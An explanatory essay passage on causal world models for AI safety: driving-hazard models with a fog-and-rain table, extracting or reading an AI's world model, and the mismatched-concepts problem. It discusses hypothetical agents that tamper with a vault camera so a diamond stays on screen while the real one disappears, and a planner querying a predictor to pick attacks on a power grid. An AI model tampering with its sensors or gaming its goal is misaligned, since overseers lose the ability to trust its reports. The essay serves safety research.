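*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a narrower paper by researchers at the University of York, starts from the premise that a model can predict well without supporting a claim that a machine is safe. Engineers need to know what happens when visibility worsens or a sensor degrades, and these are questions about interventions.

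*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a type of structural causal model (SCM) for safety assurance. The model describes the conditions in which a system can operate safely, and combines causal links, probabilities and explicit rules in a form that software can check.

A simple model of this kind might include fog, which shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles, and rain, which lengthens its stopping distance. The rule is that the car must be able to stop within its detection distance. The table assumes a speed of 72 kilometres an hour, a reaction time of half a second, and typical braking on dry and wet roads.

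| Conditions | Stopping distance | Detection distance | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 39 m | 100 m | Yes |
| Dry and foggy | 39 m | 50 m | Yes |
| Wet and clear | 60 m | 100 m | Yes |
| Wet and foggy | 60 m | 50 m | No |

Fog and rain are each safe alone but dangerous together. Engineers can use the same model to derive the requirement that the car must slow to about 65 kilometres an hour when both occur.

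This hazard might not appear in records of past driving. If test drivers always slowed to 36 kilometres an hour in fog, the car would have stopped within 18 metres even on wet roads, and the records would contain no close calls. A predictive model could then associate fog with safe driving, although the driving was safe because the drivers slowed down.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with hazard analysis and safety requirements for self-driving cars. Engineers can examine every link in this kind of causal model and test many of them on a track. They can still leave out a cause, such as mud blocking a sensor in clear weather. But a car's designers can restrict where and when it drives, so there are far fewer relevant causes to list than for an AI that works across the internet.

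### Using the model that an AI already has

People might not have to write world models for broader environments by hand. If we could extract one from a capable AI's choices between goals, as Richens, Abel and colleagues did in a simple environment, we could test the AI's plans in it before allowing the AI to act.

A more ambitious proposal is to read the AI's world model from inside its network and use that model's variables to define the AI's goal. An AI that protects the vault would then aim to keep the diamond there, rather than to produce a video that shows a diamond. Supporters argue that this could be enough for alignment even if people couldn't read the AI's plans, because tampering with the camera would no longer help the AI achieve its goal.

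**Mismatched concepts** are a problem for both proposals. An extracted model covers only the variables we ask about, so if we describe the vault by what its camera shows, the model will contain nothing about fake diamonds. Looking inside the network could reveal more, but we would have to find the variable that represents the diamond. One variable might track the stone itself and another whether people would recognise it as a diamond, and the two would agree until somebody made a convincing fake.

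The AI may also have no variable that corresponds to one of ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts social trends without representing individual people, and consider messier mismatches more likely. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. They point out that it is unclear what an honest answer would be without this assumption.

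If some concepts are useful to anything that has to predict the world, people and AI systems may both learn them, and safety methods could then rely on those shared concepts. An AI seems more likely to share our concept of "tree" than our concepts of "fair" or "harmful", which a safety specification may also need.

These problems get worse with scale. The extraction procedure estimates each transition probability separately, and a vault described by 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion billion possible transitions for each action. Translating a large network's variables could be just as difficult. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, because simulating a person seems to require a long program. But the translation may get longer as the AI's network grows, while the program that simulates a person stays the same length. For a large enough network,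 the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

**Better causal knowledge also makes an unsafe agent more capable.** Richens and Everitt's results imply that the same causal model can serve many different goals. The knowledge that would let an honest AI warn us about tampering is also what another AI would need to tamper successfully.

Friedl and colleagues describe how an agent could end up with the wrong goal. Suppose the camera works throughout training, so the same plans achieve both "keep the diamond safe" and "make the camera show a diamond". Training may produce an agent with either goal. If an agent with the camera goal later finds a way to control the camera, it will competently keep a diamond on screen while the real one disappears. An agent with a poor model of cameras might have tried this and failed, which could have warned its developers.

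A predictor without goals still has this problem, because someone can connect it to a program that has goals. A planning program could query the predictor about which of 1,000 attacks on a power grid was most likely to succeed, and accurate answers would help it choose. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is meant to withhold dangerous answers, but their safety case does not cover people misusing the predictor or the safety of agents built with it.
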